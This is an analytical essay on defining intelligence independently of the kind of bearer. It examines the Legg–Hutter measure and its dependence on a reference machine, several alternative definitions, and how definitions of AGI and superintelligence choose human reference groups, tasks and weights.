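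But two species can share a capacity without inheriting it from a common ancestor. Hoffmann puts the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which may have resembled a small flat worm, at about 600 million years ago. Octopus eyes still have the same general design as ours, and nobody doubts that octopuses see. Most of their neurons are outside the brain, largely in the arms, which can taste and touch without the brain's guidance. In one experiment, octopuses had to send an arm out of the water through a transparent maze, where it couldn't find the food by its chemical sense. Most of them guided the arm by sight, as we would, despite having a very different nervous system.

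The evidence for a shared general ability is much weaker. The best reason to expect one is that Deaner and his coauthors found something like it when they compared primate genera. But performance on different tasks correlates only weakly within most species tested, and abilities that are separate in children seem to go together in chimpanzees. Intelligence looks more like a set of abilities, some of them widely shared, than a single capacity that varies in amount.

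This makes the different-capacity claim too strong as a general rule. It may still be true of particular abilities, which we can test by looking at how a bearer succeeds and fails. A program that counts every dot will beat both the monkeys and the students at finding the total, and it won't get worse as the possible answers get closer together. But it is counting, whereas they were estimating. If another program made the same errors as the monkeys, it would be reasonable to ask whether it has the same sense of number.

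## Can intelligence be defined without reference to any kind of bearer?

A program that counts dots and a monkey that estimates their number can take the same test. A bearer-neutral definition of intelligence is based on how well each performs, regardless of what it is made of or how it works. Legg and Hutter tried to state such a definition as an equation, and several later authors have built on it or argued against it.

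In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Nearly all involve something that acts, a situation it acts in, and a goal it can reach or fail to reach. Some psychologists wrote of "a person" or "an organism", but none of these three elements requires either.

### How the measure works

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions and an *environment* is anything that responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

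The agent's score is a sum over environments:

score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V is between 0 and 1. The sum covers the infinitely many such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

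Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments for two reasons. First, infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the weights would not add up to a finite number. Second, Occam's razor says that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A formula with powers up to the fourth can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but we would not consider 58 an intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

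On this measure Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among countless others. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test.

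The measure does not depend on how an agent works inside. Even Block's machine with its stored list of replies would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent is clever inside or absurdly inefficient. They also suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from human sense organs.

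### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a single command for "play chess", the shortest chess program would be one command long. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different machine can change the K of every environment.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, K is 1 for A and 3 for B, so A has a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.125. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475. On another reference machine, K is 3 for A and 1 for B.

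| | Earns in A | Earns in B | Score if K(A) = 1 and K(B) = 3 | Score if K(A) = 3 and K(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent 1 is almost twice as intelligent as agent 2 on the first machine and about half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed and each still earns the same rewards as before.

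The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Any such machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program for anything. This is the standard reason mathematicians give for not worrying about the choice, and a 100-bit translator hardly matters when measuring how far a million-bit file can be compressed. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, about a million trillion trillion.

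Jan Leike and Hutter himself (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, some reference machine gives an agent with that rule a score as close as you like to the maximum. Even an agent that always presses the left button can score this high. They also proved that AIXI, which needs a reference machine to judge what is simple, can score close to the minimum when measured with a different one.

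The proofs use an environment that gives the agent high rewards as long as it presses the left button, and none ever again once it presses anything else. Most machines give this environment little weight, but someone can design one that gives environments like it almost all the weight. An agent that relies on such a machine may never recover from the bad choice of machine. A program that only predicts will eventually see enough data to correct its expectations, but an agent that expects every other button to end its rewards permanently will never press one to find out. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

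### What defenders reply

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, which would exclude one with a built-in chess command. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and said that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter's proofs don't refute these claims, because they rely on machines that people would choose only to cause problems for the measure.

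But someone then has to decide which machines are simple or natural. One option is to count a machine's internal states and symbols, though there are other ways to describe machines. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He imagined computers imitating one another at random, and proposed that the unnatural ones are those that are hard for the others to imitate. He then proved that this gives no answer for the set of all computers, and argued that other methods would fail too.

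In practice, researchers have simply chosen a reference machine. In 2013 Legg and Joel Veness generated random programs in a language with very few commands, used them as environments, and found that several learning algorithms ranked in about the expected order. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, asks people or programs to continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j". It uses only questions for which one answer is much simpler than the alternatives, so that the same answer will be simplest on most reference machines. Legg and Hutter object that the test measures only prediction, and that succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

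These tests show that a sensible choice of reference machine can give sensible rankings, but Legg and Hutter had hoped not to need such a choice. They had already avoided a similar one about how to weigh rewards over time. In their example, one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another averages 0.2 over 80 turns of exploring and then earns 1.0 on every turn. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Researchers usually handle such cases by choosing how steeply to discount later rewards. Legg and Hutter instead capped each environment's total reward, because they did not want "a range of tests that vary according to some free parameter". The reference machine is also a free parameter, and they found no way to remove it.

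### Can software be intelligent on its own?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are not objective, because how software behaves depends on what interprets it, and ultimately on hardware. The same string of bits might steer a robot when one computer runs it and produce gibberish on another. He calls the mistake of judging software apart from its interpreter *computational dualism*, because it treats software and hardware much as Descartes treated mind and body. AIXI is one of his main examples, since Leike and Hutter showed that its performance depends on the choice of machine.

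One choice of machine is the computer that runs the agent, and the other is the reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts. A robot with its computer inside it does one definite thing in each situation, so the first choice doesn't prevent us from scoring the whole robot. Bennett's argument is more damaging to claims about a program whose hardware nobody has specified. A chess program with one minute to move will play better on a fast computer than on an old phone, so there may be no answer to how good the program is at timed chess.

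Bennett instead treats a thinking system as part of its environment, not as a program that acts on the environment from outside. He takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise and adapt. Legg and Hutter favour the shortest explanation, but an explanation's length depends on the language used to express it. Bennett favours the explanation that is no more specific than it has to be, a property he calls weakness and thinks does not depend on the language. He derives upper limits on how intelligent a system could be, and concludes that artificial general intelligence would be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

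On his account, a system's body helps determine which distinctions it can draw, and therefore which tasks it can face. This removes the arbitrary interpreter, but only by making the definition refer to the bearer's body. Having a particular body is still different from belonging to a particular kind. Two crows have slightly different bodies, and a robot could in principle draw the same distinctions as a crow.

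### Chollet's definition: learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The program became the better player, but it seems to have learned much more slowly if we count games rather than days.

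Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. For each task, his formula roughly divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. It then averages the results, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. Suppose two students pass the same Portuguese exam after a hundred hours of lessons, but one of them already spoke Spanish. The other student learned more efficiently, because she knew less to start with.

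Legg and Hutter don't think efficiency belongs in the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us call it more intelligent. Their example is convincing about brain size and computing power, but Chollet is concerned with knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning, since a slow learner misses out on rewards while it learns. But it doesn't deduct anything for what the agent knew at the start, so an agent with the right answers built in could score as well as one that had to work them out.

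Chollet also thinks a measure of intelligence needs a human reference. One of his reasons is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when we average equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't weight environments equally. That is correct, but unequal weights favour some problems over others, and Chollet wants researchers to be open about which ones.

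His other reason is that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through points on a map but very bad at finding the longest one, though the two problems look similar. He concludes that researchers should aim for "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" and measure progress against people. A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet proposes the basic knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants, including some elementary counting and geometry and an understanding that objects persist and agents have goals. He designed the puzzles in his ARC test to require little else.

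This definition refers to humans only to determine which tasks count, so an octopus or a program could be intelligent under it. Learning things outside the human range, however quickly, wouldn't count towards that intelligence.

Chen objects that children learn better than adults, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could answer that this depends on the tasks. Children pick up an accent faster than adults, but most people would expect an adult to learn algebra faster than a six-year-old.

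### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a way to compare two agents without adding up their rewards. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. Alexander ignores the margin because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 would change nothing else about it. Alexander also thinks Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments too much influence. Almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 determine almost all of an agent's score.

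In the example with two environments, A votes for agent 1 and B votes for agent 2. *Arrow's theorem*, a result about elections, implies that with finitely many voters, every reasonable rule for combining votes makes one voter a dictator, whose preference always wins. A rule is "reasonable" here if a unanimous preference wins and the result between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Letting one environment be the dictator would be a poor way to define intelligence. Alexander shows that for any agent and any single environment, another agent earns just as much there while ignoring everything it observes, because it happens to have the right list of actions.

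With infinitely many voters, there are rules without a dictator. Each rule specifies in advance which sets of environments are large or important enough to win the election. Mathematicians call such a collection of winning sets an *ultrafilter*. They have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down, so Alexander's method is useful only for proving theorems. He adds that this partly vindicates scholars who think nobody can define intelligence.

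Alexander calls a list of environments together with such a rule an *electorate*. Every electorate ranks all agents, but two electorates can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks this is how it should be, because he says a definition should leave open any arbitrary choices that can't be avoided. One of these choices is how much risk to accept. Suppose an agent has a cautious twin that stops as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1. In environments that can also punish, the twin avoids some disasters and misses some large rewards, so which is more intelligent depends on how much one minds the disasters.

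He doesn't recommend his method for people, partly because it treats agents as fixed, whereas a chess player may improve from one game to the next.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. In his view, "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. To prove that whether a system counts as an AGI depends on how often tasks come up, he takes an agent that is good at one task and bad at another. The agent can meet the standard if only the first task comes up, but it fails if only the second does. This proof is valid but doesn't show much, because nobody would call a single-task test a test of general ability.

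Majumdar's result about small changes is more useful. Suppose the standard allows an agent to fail 5% of the time. If there is any task the agent can't do, a tester can make that task 6% of the total, and the agent no longer qualifies. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can have this effect, but his theorem requires a change bigger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change would disqualify only an agent that was already close to the limit, so the label may be more stable than he suggests.

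### How to choose between definitions

Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used four criteria from Carnap to compare definitions of intelligence, and Chen follows him. A good definition is similar to what people already mean by the word, exact, simple, and fruitful, which means that it helps scientists state general laws. Carnap thought we should ask whether such a definition is more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it made little sense to ask whether it is correct. For instance, people used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it allowed them to say more that is true of all fish.

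People who apply these criteria don't always arrive at the same definition. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports that 56% of surveyed researchers and engineers agreed with this definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Legg and Hutter disagree with the part about resources. They say that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had resources to spare.

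Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction, so that the word has the same meaning for people and machines. He includes benefit because prediction alone seems insufficient. Two people may both foresee rain when only one of them takes an umbrella, and few would call a weather forecasting system intelligent. He also distinguishes reactive prediction, such as jumping out of the way of a truck, from spontaneous prediction, such as planning a journey without any immediate prompt. He concludes that current AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or the ability to benefit.

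Chen demands that other definitions be exact. He says "memory" is a bad word to use in one because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Benefit" seems to have the same problem. A person who brings in the washing before it rains benefits by having dry clothes. Chen suggests measuring how much a laundry robot benefits by checking how wet the clothes are at the end, but the dry clothes benefit the robot's owner.

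Chen does allow an agent to value something other than itself, so he could say that the robot benefits because dry clothes are its goal. "Benefit" would then mean the same thing for the robot and the person, but it would mean little more than reaching a goal, and his definition would be much closer to Legg and Hutter's. It would also be hard to explain why a current agent that makes a plan, notices a mistake and finishes its task has not benefited from its predictions.

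### What takes the place of the kind

None of these definitions requires the bearer to be human, alive or made of any particular material. A person, a crow or a program could be the agent in Legg and Hutter's formula. But somebody must choose the environments and their weights before the formula can rank two agents, and these choices can implicitly favour one kind of bearer.

The interface, the form in which an agent receives observations and sends actions, has the same effect. Most people can solve a small maze on paper in seconds. They would probably get nowhere if the same maze arrived as a few thousand ones and zeros, one at a time, while a simple program might do better with that format. The two versions have nearly the same K, because a short program can convert one into the other. A measure that uses only the second version is formally as neutral as one that uses only the first, but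 it would give people very low scores. Beck's gibbons had a similar problem when the string lay flat on the floor.

So these definitions replace any mention of the bearer's kind with a choice of environments, interface and weights. The weights don't affect which of two agents scores higher if one *dominates* the other, meaning it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For example, an agent that earns 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B scores higher than one that earns 0.3 and 0.2, whichever reference machine sets the weights.

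However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments that a computer could simulate. For any agent, however foolish, someone can devise an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Ranking agents by dominance therefore requires leaving some environments out. That choice is much easier to defend than an exact set of weights, because hardly anyone cares how well a machine would do in an environment that rewards only pressing the left button. If a machine did better than every person at curing diseases, proving theorems, running companies and everything else on a long list of tasks that people care about, its lead on that list would not depend on a reference machine.

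## What do definitions of superintelligence compare machines with?

To test whether a machine outperforms people across many tasks, someone has to decide which tasks to include, how large the machine's lead must be, and which people it must beat. The choice of people matters because it is much easier to beat an average adult at chess than the world champion. The best-known definitions of superintelligence make these choices differently, and some leave one of them open.

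### Which humans, which tasks and what margin?

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, wrote the earliest definition that people still regularly quote. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in. The machine must be far better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. No person has ever come close to meeting this standard, because the best mathematician is hardly ever the best novelist too.

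The word "all" in Good's definition matters to his argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Without "all", the definition could include a machine that far surpassed people at everything except designing machines, and the inference would fail.

Bostrom relaxed this condition. In his 1998 paper, a superintelligence has to be "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The definition in his 2014 book covers "virtually all domains of interest" and compares the machine with "humans", without specifying which ones. A program that plays chess like a good club player is far better than most people but would lose to any grandmaster, so it matters whether "humans" means typical people or the best in each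 domain. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a machine first matches a human baseline, then the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally goes far beyond both.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects and mainly lack generality. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and take perhaps a tenth of the time.

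They also restrict these experts to the technology and knowledge of 2010. People can do more as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. Without the limit, the experts could even build a superintelligence and ask it to solve the problem, and then no machine would count as better than the experts.

A machine that matched but didn't surpass human experts at nearly everything would fall between these two standards. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It would fail Bostrom's 1998 definition, because it wouldn't be much smarter than the best people. It might meet his 2014 definition if "humans" there means typical humans.

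Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with one well-educated adult. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed such a person's cognitive versatility and proficiency. They have in mind what well-educated people can often do, not the combined knowledge of all of them. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of data on which test scores tend to go together. They test ten abilities:

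- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

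*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its reference group precisely. But it notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

This scale can't measure superintelligence, because it stops at the human level. A system that gets full marks in mathematics earns 10%, and so does one that proves theorems no human can prove. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence as a separate concept and describe it in Bostrom's words.

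| Definition | Which humans? | Which tasks? | What margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | The cleverest at each activity | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Superintelligence, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Superintelligence, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
| AGI, 2025 | A well-educated adult | Ten groups of mental abilities | At least equal |
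| AGI, 2026 | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal |
| Artificial superintelligence, 2026 | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |

### Humans as a reference point

All of these definitions mention humans, but this need not make intelligence relative to humans. A measure can refer to a kind of thing without being relative to it. In the eighteenth century, James Watt rated his steam engines by how many horses they could replace, because his customers used horses and knew what they could do. One horsepower is the power needed to lift 550 pounds by one foot every second. A car with 150 horsepower isn't powerful "for a horse", and it would be just as powerful if horses had never existed.

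A definition of superintelligence can use humans as a familiar reference point. Readers know roughly what people can do, so "far better than people" gives them an idea of what the machine can do. The machine's ability to solve a given problem doesn't depend on whether a person has tried it.

The analogy is limited, though, because intelligence has no unit like the watt, as far as anyone knows. An engine and a horse both do work in the physicist's sense, and we can measure how much each does per second in watts, without referring to horses. One horsepower is about 746 watts, but nobody can convert "a thousand times as intelligent as a human" into a unit that doesn't refer to humans. Two similar horses pulling together also do about twice the work of one, whereas two average mathematicians don't add up to one who is twice as good.

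Watt also compared engines with horses in only one respect. A horse can jump a fence and find its way home, but that didn't matter to customers who wanted to pump water out of mines. The definitions of superintelligence, by contrast, try to compare machines with people in nearly every respect.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare the mind to an engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower, and say that its weakest parts limit it. Their scoring doesn't fit this analogy well. Better pistons do nothing for a car without a fuel pump, but the scoring adds up the ten abilities, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

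The total score depends heavily on how we combine the individual scores. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. Their *geometric mean*, which we get by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is zero, because one of the scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore calculates scores under a range of averaging rules. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems on ten different capabilities and uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise uneven ones. Either kind of average may be sensible for some purpose. But a total score for intelligence is not yet much like horsepower, because an engine's power doesn't depend on the choice of an averaging rule.

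### Measuring machines in human working time

The closest thing to horsepower in AI is probably the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours of work. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each system's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system would succeed half the time.

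A time horizon of one hour refers to how long tasks take people, and the system may finish them in minutes. It doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything that takes people an hour, which would include physical tasks such as cutting hair.

METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the rise between models.

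The time horizon depends on humans more deeply than horsepower depends on horses, even though an hour is the same length for everyone. The time a task takes people measures how hard it is for people. Most people would need a long time to multiply two forty-digit numbers on paper, which a computer does instantly. A person recognises a friend's face in less than a second, but researchers took decades to build programs that do it well. If we timed crows or calculators instead, we would put the tasks in a different order, whereas replacing Watt's horse with an ox would only have changed the size of the unit. The measure is still useful for software tasks, because those that take people longer tend to be harder for AI systems too.

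METR can find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, called its time horizon, only if there are enough tasks that the system fails. By May 2026, METR had estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and had warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set contains few tasks that long, so when a system can do most of them, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

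METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find out how long they take people, and few people want to spend three months on a test. Superintelligence poses a more basic problem, because a task that no human can do has no length in human working time. Genewein and colleagues partly avoid this problem by imagining tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which comes to hundreds of thousands of years of work. Nobody could run that comparison as an experiment, so someone would have to estimate what the experts would achieve.

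### When a lead depends on weights

A machine dominates people if it does at least as well as they do at every task on a list and better at some. It is then ahead of them regardless of how much each task counts relative to the others. I. J. Good's definition requires a machine to dominate every human at all intellectual activities, and by a large margin. Judging whether a margin is large may require a scale for each activity, but not a common scale for all of them.

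The phrase "virtually all" lets in machines that lose at a few tasks, and then the weights matter again. Suppose that people and a machine take tests on twenty tasks, each marked out of 100. The machine leads the best human by 30 points on 18 of the tasks and trails by 70 points on the other two. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that the two weak tasks carry together. The machine's overall lead is then

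30 × (1 − *w*) − 70 × *w* = 30 − 100*w*

which is above zero only if *w* is less than 0.3. If all twenty tasks count equally, the two weak tasks have 10% of the weight and the machine leads by 20 points. If they have half of the weight, it trails by 20 points.

Whether 30% is a lot of weight for two tasks depends on what they are. Hardly anyone would give that much to solving anagrams and naming tunes. But if the machine can't notice its own mistakes or remember what happened yesterday, an employer may well care more about those two failings than about the 18 successes.

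We also can't settle the matter by counting the tasks on which the machine wins, because the count depends on how the tasks are divided. The machine leads on 18 out of 20, which sounds like virtually all of them. If we split each of the two weak tasks into nine smaller ones, as "writing" might be split into spelling, punctuation and so on, it leads on only 18 out of 36. With equal weights, its average goes from 20 points ahead to 20 points behind, although its abilities haven't changed.

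Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform humans in "virtually all" domains of interest, which allows for exceptions. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses this definition and illustrates it with a diagram of twenty domains, in which a superintelligence beats humans in all but three and a "savant" beats them in only two. Sotos then argues that extraordinarily capable software for biotechnology must exist before superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But biotechnology could be one of the three exceptions. There may be other reasons to expect such software first, but Bostrom's definition doesn't guarantee it.

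One way to weight tasks is by price. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a task counts for more if people pay more for it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft went further and considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does.

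Another drawback of using prices as weights is that machines change them. Companies once paid rooms full of clerks to do arithmetic, which a calculator now does for almost nothing. If a machine could do some kind of work cheaply and very well, the price of that work would probably fall, and the task would then count for less because the machine was good at it.

### The case against a single ranking

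Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that discussions of superintelligence rely on a ranking that doesn't exist. Besides their argument about weights, they object to using humans as the standard. They think the meaning of "human-level" keeps changing, since people regarded chess as a high point of human intellect until machines mastered it. They also find the choice of humans hard to justify, because apes presumably have general intelligence too and could have been the standard instead. Humans read slowly, have a small working memory, and would do badly in most places in the universe, such as the deep sea or the centre of a star. In their view, calling a language model stupid because it fails in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we use echolocation.

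The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems, including chatbots, that are far better than people in some ways and worse in others. On what she calls the standard view, an AGI behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Even if its makers fixed all its weaknesses, a chatbot would have to get worse at many things to meet this condition. She warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

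Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", and they think its strangeness affects what we can infer from its mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture of a strawberry in ways that people can't see but that cause an image classifier to identify it as a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this mistake shows only a blind spot, though it would suggest that the system is far below our level if intelligence were a single quantity. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little from a high IQ test score about what else a machine can do.

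The writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of this argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, claiming that intelligence is made up of many types of thinking and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly challenges anyone who believes in a single scale to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla.

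This is a strong argument against giving every animal and machine a single intelligence score. It also shows that many pairs have no overall ranking, and a person and one of today's chatbots may well be such a pair. But it doesn't rule out a machine more intelligent than every human. A machine that beat everyone at every task on a reasonable list would rank above us however we weighted the tasks, even if we can't rank the squirrel against the octopus.

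Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if "better than humans at everything" has a meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from us, and that savant systems are therefore much more likely than a superintelligence. This is a claim about what machines will be able to do, so it needs evidence about machines, and the lack of a common scale doesn't support it.

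Kelly supports his prediction by pointing out that, although machines as a group surpass us physically, no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, and that a tool with many uses can't beat specialised tools. Both points are reasonable, but neither is decisive. Programs are easier to combine than physical machines. A chatbot can use a calculator, for example, whereas it is hard to combine a crane with a sewing machine. And a superintelligence only has to beat people, not specialised programs.

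### Who picks the tasks?

Dominance always depends on a list of tasks, and the people who write the list choose tasks that matter to them. This makes the result relative to their interests, not to a kind of bearer, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that it brings the human bias back in. Watt's customers cared about pumping water, but that didn't make power relative to horses. Similarly, a hospital has good reason to test a program on diagnosing illnesses, and the program can beat every doctor at it.

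The choice of tasks can still be unfair. People may leave out tasks they are bad at, perhaps without realising that those tasks exist. They may also drop a task once machines are good at it, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think happened with chess. People can avoid the second problem by writing down the list before testing the machine. The first is harder to avoid, but it biases the list in favour of people, so it gives us no reason to doubt a machine's lead if the machine dominates people on that list.

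The exact list and weights also matter less if systems that do better at one task nearly always do better at the others, because most lists will then produce the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. This suggests that we can often rank AI systems against one another. It is much weaker evidence that we can rank them against people, because a model can beat earlier models at everything and still be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

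### Is human intelligence general?

Calling human-level AI "general" assumes that humans are general, which some researchers deny. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, want the field to stop aiming for AGI. They argue that evolution made people good at what helped their ancestors survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

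Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers now play much better than he does, and a program that does this isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human. This is the standard claim applied to chess, and their argument for it depends on ranking Carlsen and the program together.

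Goldfeder and colleagues report a reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

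Both sides may be right, because they mean different things by "general". Hassabis means what people could learn without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean what people can learn within those limits. The second meaning seems more useful for comparing people with machines. An old home computer with unlimited time and memory could run any program that a supercomputer can, but we learn little from this about how the two compare in practice. On the other hand, nobody needs to solve most possible problems, so a person who can learn plumbing, Portuguese and bookkeeping is general in a reasonable sense, even if there are infinitely many things she can't learn.

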